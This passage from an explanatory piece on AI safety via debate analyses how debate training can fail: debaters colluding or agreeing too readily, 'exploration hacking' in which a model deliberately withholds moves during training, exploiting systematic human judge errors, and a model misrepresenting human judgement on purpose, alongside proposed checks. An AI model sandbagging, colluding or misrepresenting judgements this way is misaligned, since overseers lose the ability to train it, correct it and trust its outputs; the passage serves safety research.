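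The reading is also wrong if Bob doesn't try to win. With ρ = 1.5 and one split, if Bob agrees with everything Alice says, she gets at least 0.444, as in an honest debate, whether her answers are true or false. David Africa, who has run debate experiments, says in the discussion of the May 2026 post that AI debaters tend to be too eager to agree. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can, and that already misaligned systems could collude.

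Bob might also hold back deliberately by not trying certain moves during training, so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One check they suggest is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If she lies on 20 per cent of questions and the retrained Bob learns to reject those answers, her average should fall from 0.444 to about 0.36. If it doesn't fall, that is some evidence that Bob had no better replies, but the result would be the same if he were still holding back.

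Kenton and colleagues made a related check by pairing Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training, because the win rate can stay steady while both debaters are still changing. After about 40 per cent of the training, later versions of either debater no longer did consistently better against a fixed opponent. This check can show that ordinary training has stopped producing improvements, but it can't rule out a better strategy.

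Systematic human error is harder to detect because it affects the verdict that the payoffs depend on. Suppose none of three drug trials found an effect, but people misread all three reports and think every trial succeeded. Alice says that most of the trials succeeded. If Bob truthfully gives every claim a probability of zero, a person wrongly confirms that the disputed trial succeeded, and Alice earns 1. If he agrees with the mistake, she earns only 0.444. Bob therefore does better by predicting what people will say, and Alice's payoff is the same as if she were right.

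Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out during training, so they worry about errors that always point the same way. They also distinguish people's own errors from those of the AI model that imitates people in most of the debates. A developer has to limit both, and the model might even misrepresent human judgement on purpose.

They suggest testing human judges on questions with known answers, designing better judging procedures, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, groups of people using weighted votes improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, while groups of AI judges showed no significant gain. Good results in mathematics may not carry over to questions without known answers, and Buhl and colleagues say it is hard to know how small the systematic error would have to be.
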